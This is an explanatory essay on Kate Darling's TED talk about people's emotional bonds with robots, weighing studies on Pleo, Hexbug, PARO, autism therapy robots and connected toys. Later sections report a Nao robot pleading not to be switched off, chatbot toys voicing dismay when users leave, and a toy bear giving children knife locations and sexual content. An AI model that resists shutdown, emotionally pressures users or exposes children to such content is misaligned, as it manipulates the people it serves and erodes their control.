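# Kate Darling's TED talk "Why we have an emotional connection to robots" (2018)

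## What did Kate Darling say in the talk, and where did she give it?

*Why we have an emotional connection to robots* (2018) is a talk of just under twelve minutes by Kate Darling, a researcher who studies how people behave around robots. She gave it in New York on 26 September 2018, and TED, a non-profit that stages and publishes short lectures, put it online on 16 October. Darling argues that people respond to robots as if they were alive, even though they know robots are machines, and that this has practical consequences. She does not think robots feel anything, and she tells the audience that engineers are "pretty far away" from building one that could.

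Anthropomorphism means attributing human or animal qualities, such as intentions and feelings, to something that may not have them. Darling never uses the word in the talk, but she describes the same thing when she speaks of wanting to "personify" robots and of projecting life onto them. The tendency is clearly much older than robots. In a later lecture at Duke University, where she did use the verb "anthropomorphize", her examples included teddy bears and smiley faces on paper, according to Duke Sanford, the university's public policy school.

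A social robot is designed to engage people socially, through movement, sound, a face or speech. Companionship is one common purpose. The University of Glasgow reported in *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (Robohub, 2026) that animal-like or anime-style faces and voices could maximise a robot companion's emotional appeal. Darling works in human-robot interaction, the research field that studies how people behave with robots and respond to them. Many of the robots she talks about are not social robots, such as those that clean floors or dispose of bombs.

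### The event

Darling gave the talk at "TEDSalon: Society 5.0", an evening that TED and Samsung presented together at 837, Samsung's space in New York. The TED Blog post *Society 5.0* (2018) describes the event. Carmel Coscia, a marketing vice president at Samsung Electronics America, welcomed the audience. The evening was not a TEDx event, though TED's label for the video, "TED Salon Samsung", is easy to mistake for the name of one. Independent organisers run TEDx events under a licence from TED, whereas TED co-hosted this one.

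The event's theme was connected technology, and robots were a small part of the programme. Aruna Srinivasan of the mobile trade group GSMA spoke about networked sensors, Tamas Kocsis about a decentralised web, Brian Mullins about augmented reality and Douglas Rushkoff about keeping a place for humans in the digital future. Of the other talks that evening, the one by Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council was closest in subject to Darling's. He introduced Cayla, a real Bluetooth-connected doll whose terms of use let the manufacturer use recordings of children for advertising. Darling's own example of a toy that listens, a robotic teddy bear, was hypothetical.

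### Darling in 2018 and now

At the time of the talk, Darling was a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, where she ran experiments on human-robot interaction. She had come to robots from law and economics. She graduated from law school, earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich with a thesis on copyright, and co-taught a course on robot ethics at Harvard Law School with Lawrence Lessig. As late as 2017, the American Bar Association gave her an award for her work on intellectual property. Her background shows in the talk, where she moves quickly from what people feel about a machine to who might profit from that feeling and what rules might follow.

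The biography TED published with the video lists Darling at MIT, which is out of date. The MIT Media Lab's profile page now lists her as a past member and former research scientist in its Personal Robots group. On 26 September 2023, the AI Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced that it had hired her to lead its study of ethics and societal impact. The organisation is now called the Robotics and AI Institute, and Darling writes on her website that she leads its Robotics, Ethics & Society research team.

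She gave the talk as a university researcher and now works for the Robotics and AI Institute, which has a corporate owner. Marc Raibert, the founder of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, set up the institute in 2022. In November 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026) reported that SoftBank had completed its purchase of the institute from Hyundai Motor Group. Her move to the institute does not seem to have made her less critical of industry. At a conference in Barcelona in March 2026, she complained that companies "are rewarded for profit" and called for regulation that supports workers, according to Nextgov's *Robotics ethicist calls for stronger US guardrails as automation accelerates* (2026).

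### The dinosaur in the living room

Darling opens with a story from "about 10 years ago", so around 2008, when she ordered a Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur. She ordered it because she had always loved robots and admired this one's motors, touch sensors, and infrared camera. It also had a tilt sensor, so it began to cry when someone held it upside down.

She thought this was "super cool" and wanted to show it off, so she told a friend to pick the Pleo up by the tail and see what it did. They watched it struggle and cry out, and after a few seconds this started to bother her. "OK, that's enough now," she said. "Let's put him back down." Then she stroked the robot to make it stop crying.

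Darling calls the Pleo "it" through most of the story, as one would expect from somebody listing its sensors, but switches to "him" when she wants the demonstration to end.

Darling calls the experience weird for two reasons. The first is that she was not especially maternal at the time. She had since had a baby, nine months before the talk, and jokes that babies also squirm when held upside down. The second reason, which the rest of the talk builds on, is that she "knew exactly how this machine worked" and still felt compelled to be kind to it. A brief explanation should correct someone who mistakenly believes that a toy is in pain, but Darling held no such belief. If her reaction is typical, then telling people that a robot is only a machine, even with a label on the box, will not do much to change how they treat it.

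Darling's reaction may not be typical, since the story is one robot enthusiast's decade-old memory. She does not offer the story as proof. She says that the experience made her curious, and that she spent the following ten years trying to understand why she had comforted the robot.

### The argument, step by step

Darling says her first finding was that "it's not just me". She mentions an army colonel who stopped the test of a mine-clearing robot because he found it inhumane to watch, soldiers who hold funerals for bomb-disposal robots, and people who name their Roomba robot vacuum and feel bad for it when it gets stuck under the couch.

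Darling grants that science fiction and pop culture have prepared people to see robots as characters, but she thinks there is a deeper reason people respond to robots as if they were alive. She says people are "biologically hardwired" to project intent and life onto movement around them that seems autonomous. The object has to move, share physical space with the person, and look as if it moves by itself. A Roomba meets all three conditions without a face or voice, while a toaster does not. In her Duke lecture, Darling gave an evolutionary explanation that she left out of the 2018 talk. She said humans evolved to scan their surroundings for other agents, so their brains treat a self-moving object differently from a tool that lies still. Her example was Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Its engineers designed it for stability and mobility, not charm, but the public responds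 to it with both fear and affection.

A plain disc can set off the response, but designers can deliberately make it much stronger. Darling says that eyes, faces and certain movements work because people link them "automatically, subconsciously" with states of mind. The Pleo's manufacturer, for example, designed it to cry when upside down. Darling is confident that people respond to such cues even when they know the robot isn't real, and cites human-robot interaction research. At Duke she added a qualification missing from the TED talk, that eyes, names and voices can backfire because people react badly to a machine that seems social and then behaves unpredictably.

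Darling then says that robots are moving from behind factory walls into workplaces and homes, and that the new ones can sense, learn and make decisions on their own. She suggests that the best comparison for life with them may be the long human history with animals, some of which people have used as tools and some of which they have kept as companions. She acknowledges that animals are alive and robots are not, but bases the comparison on how people treat them. "But we feel for them," she says of robots, "and that matters".

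People's emotional attachment to robots can be harmful or useful. Darling says that a soldier who becomes attached to a robot may use it badly, which can be "anything from inefficient to dangerous". For other robots, attachment is the purpose, as with those that engage autistic children and PARO, a robotic baby seal for people with dementia. Companies can also profit from the attachment. Darling asks whether it is acceptable for a child's teddy bear robot to record private conversations, or for a sex robot to offer "compelling in-app purchases". She argues that robots sold for profit raise questions of consumer protection and privacy. Because the harms and benefits come from the same human response, a designer cannot simply remove the harms and keep the benefits.

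### The question she leaves open

For nearly eight minutes, Darling talks about how people's feelings affect their dealings with robots. In the last third of the talk, she turns to how robots might affect people. She leads up to this with two examples from her own work. In a workshop, participants balked at destroying Pleos, and in a laboratory study, more empathetic people hesitated longer before hitting a Hexbug, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. Both examples concern the empathy people already have, but she thinks the field should now ask, "Can robots change people's empathy?"

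The meaning of "empathy" shifts slightly here. Feeling sorry for a crying dinosaur is a passing reaction, but Darling is asking about something closer to what psychologists call trait empathy, a person's lasting tendency to empathise. Evidence that empathetic people are gentler with robots does not settle whether spending time with robots changes how empathetic people are. Darling poses this as a new question, though a listener who hears the two ideas within a minute of each other could easily confuse them.

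Darling gives the example of a child who kicks a robotic dog. Parents might step in out of respect for property, but she asks whether they should also do so because the child may become more likely to kick a real dog. She says the same question applies to adults, and compares it to the old dispute about violent video games, except that people react more intensely to a physical object than to images on a screen. Violence towards lifelike robots, she says, could be a healthy outlet, or it could be "training our cruelty muscles". If it is an outlet, a person who smashes robots should afterwards be less violent towards living beings, rather than more violent as the training view predicts. She doesn't mention the possibility that it makes no difference either way, but her question leaves room for it.

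Her answer is "We don't know". She says only that an answer could affect behaviour, social norms and perhaps rules about what people may do to certain robots, similar to animal cruelty laws. She does not call for such rules in the talk.

### How sure she is of each part

Darling says emphatically that "we know, we know that people respond" to lifelike cues. She states just as flatly that this response is biological, but the talk gives less support for that claim. All of its examples involve people who grew up with cartoons, pets and talking toys, so they fit a learned habit about as well as an inborn one. Most of her practical conclusions would still hold if the response were learned, since a company can exploit a learned attachment too. But a learned response might fade as robots become ordinary household objects, while an inborn one presumably would not, so her talk of a coming era of human-robot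 interaction fits better with an inborn response.

She becomes more careful as she goes on. She thinks it is "plausible" that people will come to treat some robots as they have treated animals. She says the workshop "wasn't a controlled study, obviously", and the Hexbug experiment was "just a little study", part of research that is beginning to suggest there "may be" a link between empathy and behaviour around robots. She takes no position on whether robots change people. Her closing point, which doesn't depend on the answer, is that most of what she learned in ten years was about human psychology, and that when a child is kind to a Roomba, the robot reflects "our own humanity".

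TED's summaries are somewhat less cautious than the talk. Near the start, Darling says that an instinct like hers "might actually have consequences", but the TED Blog post changes "might" to "can". The same post describes the emotional connection to robots as "illogical", a word she never uses in the talk.

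## Do people really respond to robots as if they were alive?

People often do, but the talk's examples vary widely in how much they prove. Experiments give fair support to the idea that people feel sorry for robots and hesitate to harm some of them, but much less to Darling's claim that movement alone triggers the response. Her own laboratory study is one reason to doubt that claim.

### Soldiers, vacuum cleaners and their names

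The story of the colonel and the mine-clearing robot is the weakest evidence, because it rests on one man's word. Joel Garreau reported it in "Bots on the Ground", a 2007 Washington Post article, after hearing it from Mark Tilden, the physicist who built the robot. Tilden was delighted that his machine kept crawling as it lost its legs. Garreau did not name the colonel, and the colonel's reasons come only from Tilden, whose test the colonel had just stopped. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, quoted the Post's version, in which the robot has one leg left. When she told the story at Harvard a year later, the robot had two or three legs left, according to Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*. This difference hardly matters and is to be expected when people retell an anecdote.

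The evidence is better for the soldiers who name and mourn their bomb-disposal robots. For *The Quiet Professional*, her doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists about the machines they used every day. Armstrong reports in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* that many had named their robots, usually after a celebrity or a current wife or girlfriend, and some had painted the name on the side. When a robot blew up, their first reaction was anger at losing expensive equipment, but some then added "poor little guy" or said they had held a funeral for it.

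The evidence for the gun salutes that Darling mentions is weaker. Audra Schroeder of the Daily Dot quoted an anonymous Reddit comment saying that soldiers at Taji, in Iraq, gave a lost robot a Purple Heart and a burial with a 21-gun salute. The comment may well be true, but it doesn't establish whether the soldiers held the funeral out of grief, as a joke, or as some of both.

All the specialists in Carpenter's study defined the robot as a mechanical tool, and they told her that the chance of losing it did not affect whether they sent it into danger. Carpenter doubted that people could separate attachment from decisions so completely. But if the specialists were right about themselves, they spoke of the robot somewhat as they would of a pet and still used it as equipment, which falls short of treating it as alive.

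The Roomba example has the same difficulty. Darling said on Science Friday's *How Strong Is The Human-Robot Bond?* that, according to the manufacturer, customers who send in a Roomba for repair often ask for the same one back. She took this as a sign of how people respond to an object that moves around by itself. But listeners wrote in to the same programme about a stand mixer called Betty, which gets a pat for a job well done, and a college car whose owner cried at losing it. People clearly become fond of machines that do not seem to move of their own accord, so naming a Roomba or wanting the same one back is weak evidence that its movement causes the attachment.

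### The dinosaur workshop

Darling and her friend Hannes Gassert ran their workshop at the Lift conference in Geneva in February 2013. They handed out Pleos, the same model of toy dinosaur that had made her uneasy in her living room. In the talk, she says five teams played with five robots for about an hour. Her account in Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* (2013), published two months after the event, describes four groups and an hour and a half, while Zuckerman's notes record six robots. The accounts agree on the main events.

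The teams named their dinosaurs, played with them and, as Darling recalled on Hidden Brain's *Could You Kill A Robot*, entered them in a fashion contest. The organisers then brought out a hammer and a hatchet and told everyone to torture and kill the robots, but nobody would strike one. The organisers offered each team the chance to save its own dinosaur by destroying another team's. One woman tried to hit a rival team's Pleo but ended up petting it. A man took the hatchet to a Pleo named Ralf only after the organisers threatened to destroy every robot.

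The woman with the hammer seems to have felt something for the toy, but the participants also had other reasons to refuse. The Pleos belonged to someone else and were too expensive for Darling to use in an experiment with a hundred people. The participants were in a room full of people, and once a few had refused, anyone who swung the hammer would have stood out. Darling felt similar pressure when the host of Hidden Brain handed her a hammer on stage and asked her to destroy a Pleo. She declined, saying that it "would say something about me as a person".

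People's concern for their reputation doesn't entirely explain the feeling, because smashing a toy only looks bad if onlookers also feel there is something cruel about it. The toy's price is harder to rule out as an explanation, since people also hesitate to take a hatchet to an expensive camera.

A comparison group would have helped. After Darling described the Geneva workshop at Harvard, Andy Sellars of the Digital Media Law Project objected that she could have got the same result with stuffed animals. She replied that the psychologist Sherry Turkle had found that children distinguish between robots and stuffed animals, but that doesn't show what the adults in Geneva would have done. Fisher's *Is It OK to Torture or Murder a Robot?* describes an informal test for the radio show Radiolab in 2011 that came closer to such a comparison. Freedom Baird of MIT asked children to hold a Barbie doll,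 a hamster and a Furby upside down for as long as they felt comfortable. They held the doll until their arms got tired. They soon put down the wriggling hamster, and a little later the Furby, a furry talking robot that cried and said "Me scared". The children were old enough to know that the Furby was a toy.

Some people are less gentle with robots. At the same Harvard event, Chris Peterson said he had spent much of his teens blowing up Furbies in the woods. Darling reported in 2012 that online videos of people "torturing" Pleos amused some viewers and upset others so much that they condemned the video makers for cruelty. The workshop shows that a group of adults can become very reluctant to destroy a robot after playing with it for an hour, but not how common that reluctance is or what caused it.

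### Touching robots and watching people hurt them

The first laboratory study in the talk comes from Stanford. Darling says it showed that people become "really uncomfortable" when asked to touch a robot's private parts. Jamy Li, Wendy Ju and Byron Reeves ran the study with ten students. A small humanoid robot gave each student an anatomy lesson and asked them to touch or point to parts of its body, while a sensor measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with arousal. Skin conductance rose more when students touched the robot's buttocks or genitals than when they touched its hands or feet. There was no such difference when they only pointed.

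The students reacted physically, which is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire. But skin conductance also rises when someone is amused, surprised or embarrassed in front of a researcher, so "uncomfortable" is Darling's interpretation. Ten students is also a very small sample for a claim about people in general.

In 2013, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues ran a study closer to the Pleo workshop, showing people one video of someone "torturing" a Pleo and another of someone treating it normally. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, report that the torture video produced more physiological arousal and more negative emotion. Both videos showed a Pleo, so seeing a robot dinosaur can't by itself explain the difference. Viewers also weren't being asked to break an expensive toy themselves, though some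 may still have disliked the waste.

A larger experiment from October 2025 supports the same conclusion, with complications. For *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people recruited online to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. One showed a person breaking the legs off a spider-like robot one by one, another showed people kicking and pushing a two-legged robot until it fell over, and the third showed people hitting, shoving and taunting a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Viewers then rated their own anger, and the ratings averaged 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. The spider's average was significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

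The robots in Yang and colleagues' study differed in how they were abused as well as in how human they looked, so the study doesn't establish their conclusion that people care more about robots that look more human. Kicking and taunting look like bullying, but pulling off legs can look like an engineering test, and some viewers of the spider video thought it was one. The study also had no videos of people treating the robots normally, so it can't separate anger at the abuse from the reaction each robot would have provoked without it. Yang and colleagues write that both of the more human-like robots provoked significantly more guilt than the spider, but by their own figures the difference between the humanoid and the spider is not statistically significant.

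The spider video also comes closest to testing the colonel's story, since it shows a many-legged machine losing its legs one after another. It made people less angry than either of the other videos did. Several viewers only wondered how many legs the robot could lose and still walk, which was roughly Tilden's attitude. Others felt sorry for it and were puzzled by their own reaction. One wrote "I did irrationally feel bad for it", which closely matches Darling's account of her own feelings. The reactions suggest that some people would respond as the colonel did and many would not.

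*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, January 2026) reported similar anger at the mistreatment of the same three robots, again from 201 people. This is almost certainly the same sample. Both papers report an average age of 43.60, 107 men and 93 women, and identical statistics for how human the robots seemed. The later paper does not mention the overlap, and cites the earlier one as previous research that agrees with its findings. The two papers should count as one experiment rather than a replicated result.

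### The Hexbug study

Darling's experiment with Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal avoids two problems with the Geneva workshop. Its robot, the Hexbug Nano, is a small, cheap toy, and each participant received one as thanks for taking part. Participants also made their decision without a roomful of other participants watching. Unlike the video studies, the experiment could also measure what people did to a robot in front of them.

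The researchers recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and did not tell them beforehand that they would have to hit anything. Each person first watched a Hexbug robot, which either scuttled about or lay still. Some then read a story that introduced the robot as "Frank", who was friendly, easily distracted and fond of the colour red. Others read a story that gave it a past but no name or personality, in which "this object" had escaped from the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. Combining the two kinds of movement with the three story conditions produced six groups of 16 to 18 people. The experimenter then handed each participant a mallet and told them to strike the robot.

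The researchers measured how many seconds passed between the end of the instruction and the blow. If someone refused, they recorded one second more than the longest measured wait. People who had read no story waited 3.53 seconds on average, compared with 5.44 for those who had read about Frank and 6.06 for those who had read about the escape. Giving the robot a name and personality therefore did not make people wait longer than giving it only a history.

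The evidence for those differences is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the direction they had predicted. This halves the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if stories had no effect. The two p-values were about 0.045 and 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. With ordinary two-tailed tests, both would have been about 0.09, and neither result would have been significant.

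The result for empathy is stronger. Participants completed three scales from a standard questionnaire on trait empathy, and the researchers split them into a higher and a lower half on each. People high in empathic concern, meaning compassion for others, waited 6.39 seconds, and the rest waited 3.55. This difference remained significant after a correction for testing three scales. The other two scales, which measured how readily people identify with fictional characters and how distressed they become when they see others suffer, showed no significant difference.

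Someone may wait because the toy seems valuable, or because a scientist has just asked them to do something odd. Darling and colleagues argue that if those were the only reasons, compassionate people would not wait longer than others. The argument is good but not conclusive, because compassionate people might also be more anxious about breaking other people's things.

Movement made no significant difference. People who had watched a moving Hexbug waited 4.84 seconds, and those who had watched a still one waited 5.13. The averages look different once they are separated by story:

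| | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Moving Hexbug | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |
| Still Hexbug | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |

Stories had a clear effect only when the robot lay still. Without a story, people waited longer to hit a robot that had moved, as Darling would expect, but the difference was not significant. With only about 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't establish whether movement matters.

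The researchers offer two explanations. Some participants said they disliked cockroaches or bugs, so lifelike scuttling may have made them more willing to strike the Hexbug and others less willing, and the two effects would cancel out. Alternatively, the stories may have led people to expect a more capable creature than the Hexbug turned out to be once it moved. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the results and didn't test either one in this study.

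### Is the response "hardwired"?

The talk probably gives listeners the wrong idea about the role of movement in the Hexbug study. Darling says that people smashed Hexbugs "that move around in a really lifelike way". She leaves out that about half of the robots lay still, that movement made no significant difference, and that some participants had read stories about them. Among people who saw a still Hexbug and read nothing about it, greater empathic concern was not associated with longer hesitation. Darling was more forthcoming in an interview for *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (Lalji, 2015), where she said that empathetic people "didn't much care about the object when it was just an object". But in the same interview she called movement "the big driver" of people's emotional responses.

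Darling's claim that people are "biologically hardwired" to see life in moving things has some support. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box. All but one of the 34 students they asked to describe it told a story about living characters who chased, fought or hid from one another. Later researchers found that such impressions come quickly and are hard to suppress, even for viewers who know they are looking at shapes. György Gergely and colleagues reported in 1995 that year-old infants seem to expect a moving circle to take the sensible route to its goal, and look longer when it makes a pointless jump. Infants that young have not grown up on science fiction, but they have had time to learn a good deal, so "biologically hardwired" is stronger than this evidence allows. Darling's wording in MIT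 Media Lab's *Do Robots Need a Code of Ethics?*, that our brains "may be" hardwired this way, is about right.

But people don't necessarily spare a moving object because they see it as alive. A person who swats a fly knows it is alive, and people who hate cockroaches may hit one harder because it runs. Heider and Simmel's students saw intentions in triangles, but nobody asked whether they would mind tearing one up. Darling's claim about perception could be correct even if movement doesn't make anyone kinder to a Hexbug. In her study, a story and people's own compassion seem to have made them hold back. In Geneva, an hour of play with a toy that whimpers may have had the same effect.

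The response may also fade over time, which would make "hardwired" the wrong word for it. Much of the research on robots builds on work from the 1990s by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others, who found that people apply social rules even to desktop computers. In one experiment, people rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating, as if to spare its feelings. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2023 and did not find this effect. She suggested that people treat machines socially while the technology is new to them and stop once it becomes familiar. The effect may last longer with robots, because they move and share a room with people. But the experiments described here lasted minutes, and the Pleo workshop lasted at most an hour and a half, which is too short to show how someone feels about a Roomba after ten years.

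## When is attachment to a robot useful, and when can it be exploited?

Robots are good at holding people's attention, but trials provide much weaker evidence that this helps people. In the largest trial of PARO, the robotic seal did only slightly better than a plush toy. Companies can also exploit attachment. There is stronger evidence that they do this with chatbots than with robots, although some new toys are both.

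### PARO against a plush seal

Darling recalls describing PARO at a party to a woman who thought it was horrible to give people robots instead of human care. Darling agrees that replacing human care would be terrible, but says PARO replaces animal therapy in places that can't use real animals. She thinks it can do this because people "consistently" treat it more like an animal than a device.

Animals are hard to bring into care homes. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* reports that most Australian homes do not let residents keep pets, and that contact with animals raises worries about infection. Showing that a robot is a good substitute is harder, because a resident who enjoys stroking PARO may just like having something soft to hold.

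Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested this directly. They randomly assigned 28 care homes in Queensland, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups. In nine homes, residents spent 15 minutes with PARO three times a week for ten weeks, with nobody guiding them. In ten homes, residents had the same sessions with a PARO that was just a plush toy, its robotic features disabled. The other nine homes carried on as usual. The researchers filmed the residents and coded the videos, and care staff rated agitation on a questionnaire.

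The numbers below are effect sizes, which measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Moyle and colleagues consider 0.2 small and 0.6 medium.

| After ten weeks | PARO compared with plush toy | PARO compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not applicable |
| Positive talk | More (0.29) | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | More (0.20) |
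| Agitation on video | No significant difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The trial found no difference between PARO and the plush seal on pleasure or agitation, so it does not show that PARO's benefits came from its robotics, even though the plush seal did not significantly beat usual care on either measure. PARO did give residents more pleasure than the toy in the first week, with an effect size of 0.59, but that advantage was no longer significant by the fifth week, which looks like novelty wearing off. Five weeks after the sessions ended, there was little sign of lasting benefit.

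PARO also upset a few people. Moyle and colleagues saw more anger in the PARO group than in the usual-care group in the first and fifth weeks, and traced it to a small number of residents. Some disliked being interrupted or having other residents handle the seal, and some were angry when the researchers took it away.

Mervin, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation*, calculated the costs in the same trial. PARO cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the toy cost $37.26 more. Each point of improvement on the agitation questionnaire cost $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the toy. These ratios are uncertain because the agitation scores did not differ significantly between groups, but they give a care home no reason to prefer the robot.

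Later research has not made the case much stronger. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials of various care robots, with 2,476 participants. Of the seven kinds of outcome they examined, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and apathy in dementia, improved significantly, by 0.44 standard deviations across six trials. For five of the six trials, the result was no longer significant when they left out that trial alone. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

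A newer PARO trial had more encouraging but inconclusive results. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, compared one session a week with three among 85 residents of Japanese group homes. After a month, care workers reported significantly less burden in the homes with three sessions, but residents' symptoms did not differ significantly. Every home had PARO, so the trial cannot show whether the robot is better than a toy or nothing. The pandemic also ended the trial early, and one of the researchers works at the institute that developed PARO.

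### Replacement and deception

Darling's reply to the woman at the party describes how care homes ought to use PARO. Moyle and colleagues agree with her, writing that the robot should not replace staff time but can fill periods when staff are busy elsewhere. But a care home short of staff would be tempted to stretch those periods. Inoue and colleagues begin their paper with Japan's shortage of care workers, and asked staff to avoid joining in once PARO was on the table. That was a reasonable way to test the robot on its own, but an overstretched home might use it the same way. Nothing about PARO prevents this, so the woman's worry is reasonable even if Darling is right about the robot's purpose.

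A deeper objection is that the comfort rests on deception. In "The March of the Robot Dogs" (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people can benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is, and that it is wrong to encourage the delusion. Darling's own story is a partial answer, since she comforted her Pleo while knowing exactly how it worked. But PARO is meant for residents with dementia, some of whom may be unable to keep in mind that it is a machine.

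The best reply is that comfort doesn't require a false belief. Adults hold soft toys without thinking they are alive, and a care worker who hands over PARO can answer honestly if a resident asks what it is. Moyle and colleagues' results support this, because a seal that did nothing was not clearly worse for residents' mood than a working one. I think this answers Sparrow's general claim, but not the case of a resident who believes the seal is alive and worries about feeding it. The same finding also weakens the case for buying the robot, since a plush toy offers similar comfort with less pretence.

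### Autistic children, dogs and classrooms

Trials with autistic children also found more engagement but no clear gain in results. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials that targeted imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person). In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years had 12 sessions in a clinic. Those who worked with a robot were more engaged than those who had conventional therapy, but their outcomes were equivalent. In the second, 63 slightly older children had five sessions with a simpler set-up meant for schools and homes, and outcomes were again equivalent.

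Equivalence to standard therapy is good news if that therapy works and the robot makes it cheaper or easier to provide. But as The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) notes, neither trial had a group of children who received no therapy, so some of the improvement may have come from the children growing older. A human mediator also sat in on the robot sessions in the clinic, so that trial did not test whether a robot could replace a person.

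Kim and Jeon pooled five earlier autism trials, with 151 children in total. The average effect on social and communication skills favoured robots by 0.45 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, compatible with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. They also consider it unresolved whether skills children practise with a robot carry over to people.

*A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted* (Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen, 2025) more directly tested Darling's idea that robots can stand in for animals. It compared five sessions with a real dog, five with a robot dog, and no treatment among 65 children with autism or Down syndrome. According to their parents, the children who worked with a real dog improved more than both other groups in emotional attunement and emotion regulation. The groups did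 not differ significantly on four other measures. Most of the weakest individual results came from the robot group.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the robot. The researchers recruited the robot group separately, and one of them ran all its sessions at a university, while experienced therapists worked with their own dogs elsewhere. The robot was a fairly simple toy. Still, the trial does not support the idea that a robot dog can do a real dog's job, and a clinic should want better evidence before using one for children who are allergic to dogs or afraid of them.

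The evidence on robots in teaching was more favourable at the time of the talk. In their review *Social robots for education* (2018), Tony Belpaeme and colleagues concluded that robots could match human tutors on restricted tasks. Those tasks are much narrower than a teacher's job, and Darling speaks only of robots working alongside teachers.

### How attachment gives a seller leverage

In Darling's first example of harmful attachment, a soldier might hesitate to send a robot where it is needed, or take a risk to save it. The bomb-disposal specialists whom Carpenter interviewed denied that their fondness for robots had this effect, so the danger is plausible but unproven. In her other two examples, the teddy bear and the sex robot, there is a company that can profit from the owner's feelings, unlike in the first.

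Attachment can make people disclose more. A child may tell a teddy bear things she would never type into a form, and a microphone in the bear also picks up other people in the room. *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*, an MIT Media Lab report of an earlier talk by Darling, raises the possibility, without offering evidence, that people would share sensitive information more readily with a robot that seems partly human than with a "mere" computer.

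Attachment can also make it feel unkind to refuse or leave. Aike Horstmann and colleagues tested something similar in 2018 with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They asked participants to switch Nao off after working with it, and Nao begged about half of them not to. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, and the rest took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea. The experiment didn't involve selling anything, but a company could use the same plea to sell a subscription. In-app purchases in a sex robot therefore differ from those in a game, because the sales pitch would come from something the customer is attached to and could feel bad about refusing.

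The company may also control whether the robot keeps working. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing, and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would probably stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend. Embodied had run out of money and was not trying to exploit anyone, but a company with the same control could charge a family a great deal to keep its robot running.

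### Cayla and the toys that followed

Cayla, the connected doll that Finn Myrstad described on the same evening, used a phone app and speech recognition to hold conversations. Before using it, a family had to accept terms that allowed advertising, changes without notice, and the sharing of information with unnamed third parties, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Connected toys violate European consumer law*. The app sent whatever a child said to Nuance Communications, an American speech-recognition company. Nuance replied that it did not use or sell voice data for marketing.

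The doll was also insecure. The consultancy Bouvet tested it for the council and found that a stranger could connect to it just by searching for nearby Bluetooth devices (*Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys*, 2016).

Cayla's recorded phrases come closest to Darling's concern about exploiting attachment. Communications of the ACM reported that the doll said she loved Disney films, and that the app's provider had a commercial relationship with Disney. A child who thinks of a doll as a friend is likely to hear this as a friend's opinion. The hidden advertising worked better because the child liked the doll, whereas the insecure Bluetooth connection would have been just as bad in a baby monitor.

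Germany's network regulator banned the Cayla doll in February 2017 because it was a concealed device that could transmit sound unnoticed (Bundesnetzagentur, 2017). A ban on those grounds protects a family's privacy, but it would not stop a robot with a visible microphone from pressing its owner to buy things. Shops elsewhere also withdrew the doll, according to *Society 5.0*, though Myrstad warned that organisations like his "can't be everywhere".

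Toys have since become much better at conversation. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of several toys that run on AI chatbots. One of them, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling it. PIRG also found that some toys expressed dismay when the user said it was time to leave, which is closer to the kind of pressure Darling had in mind.

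Her hypothetical teddy bear also has a close real counterpart. In January 2026, Wired reported that Bondu, a maker of AI stuffed toys, had left more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations open to anyone with a Google account. Two security researchers discovered the problem, and the company fixed it quickly. The security failure shows how much a child's toy can now record, though it does not show that Bondu misused the conversations.

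### Companion apps

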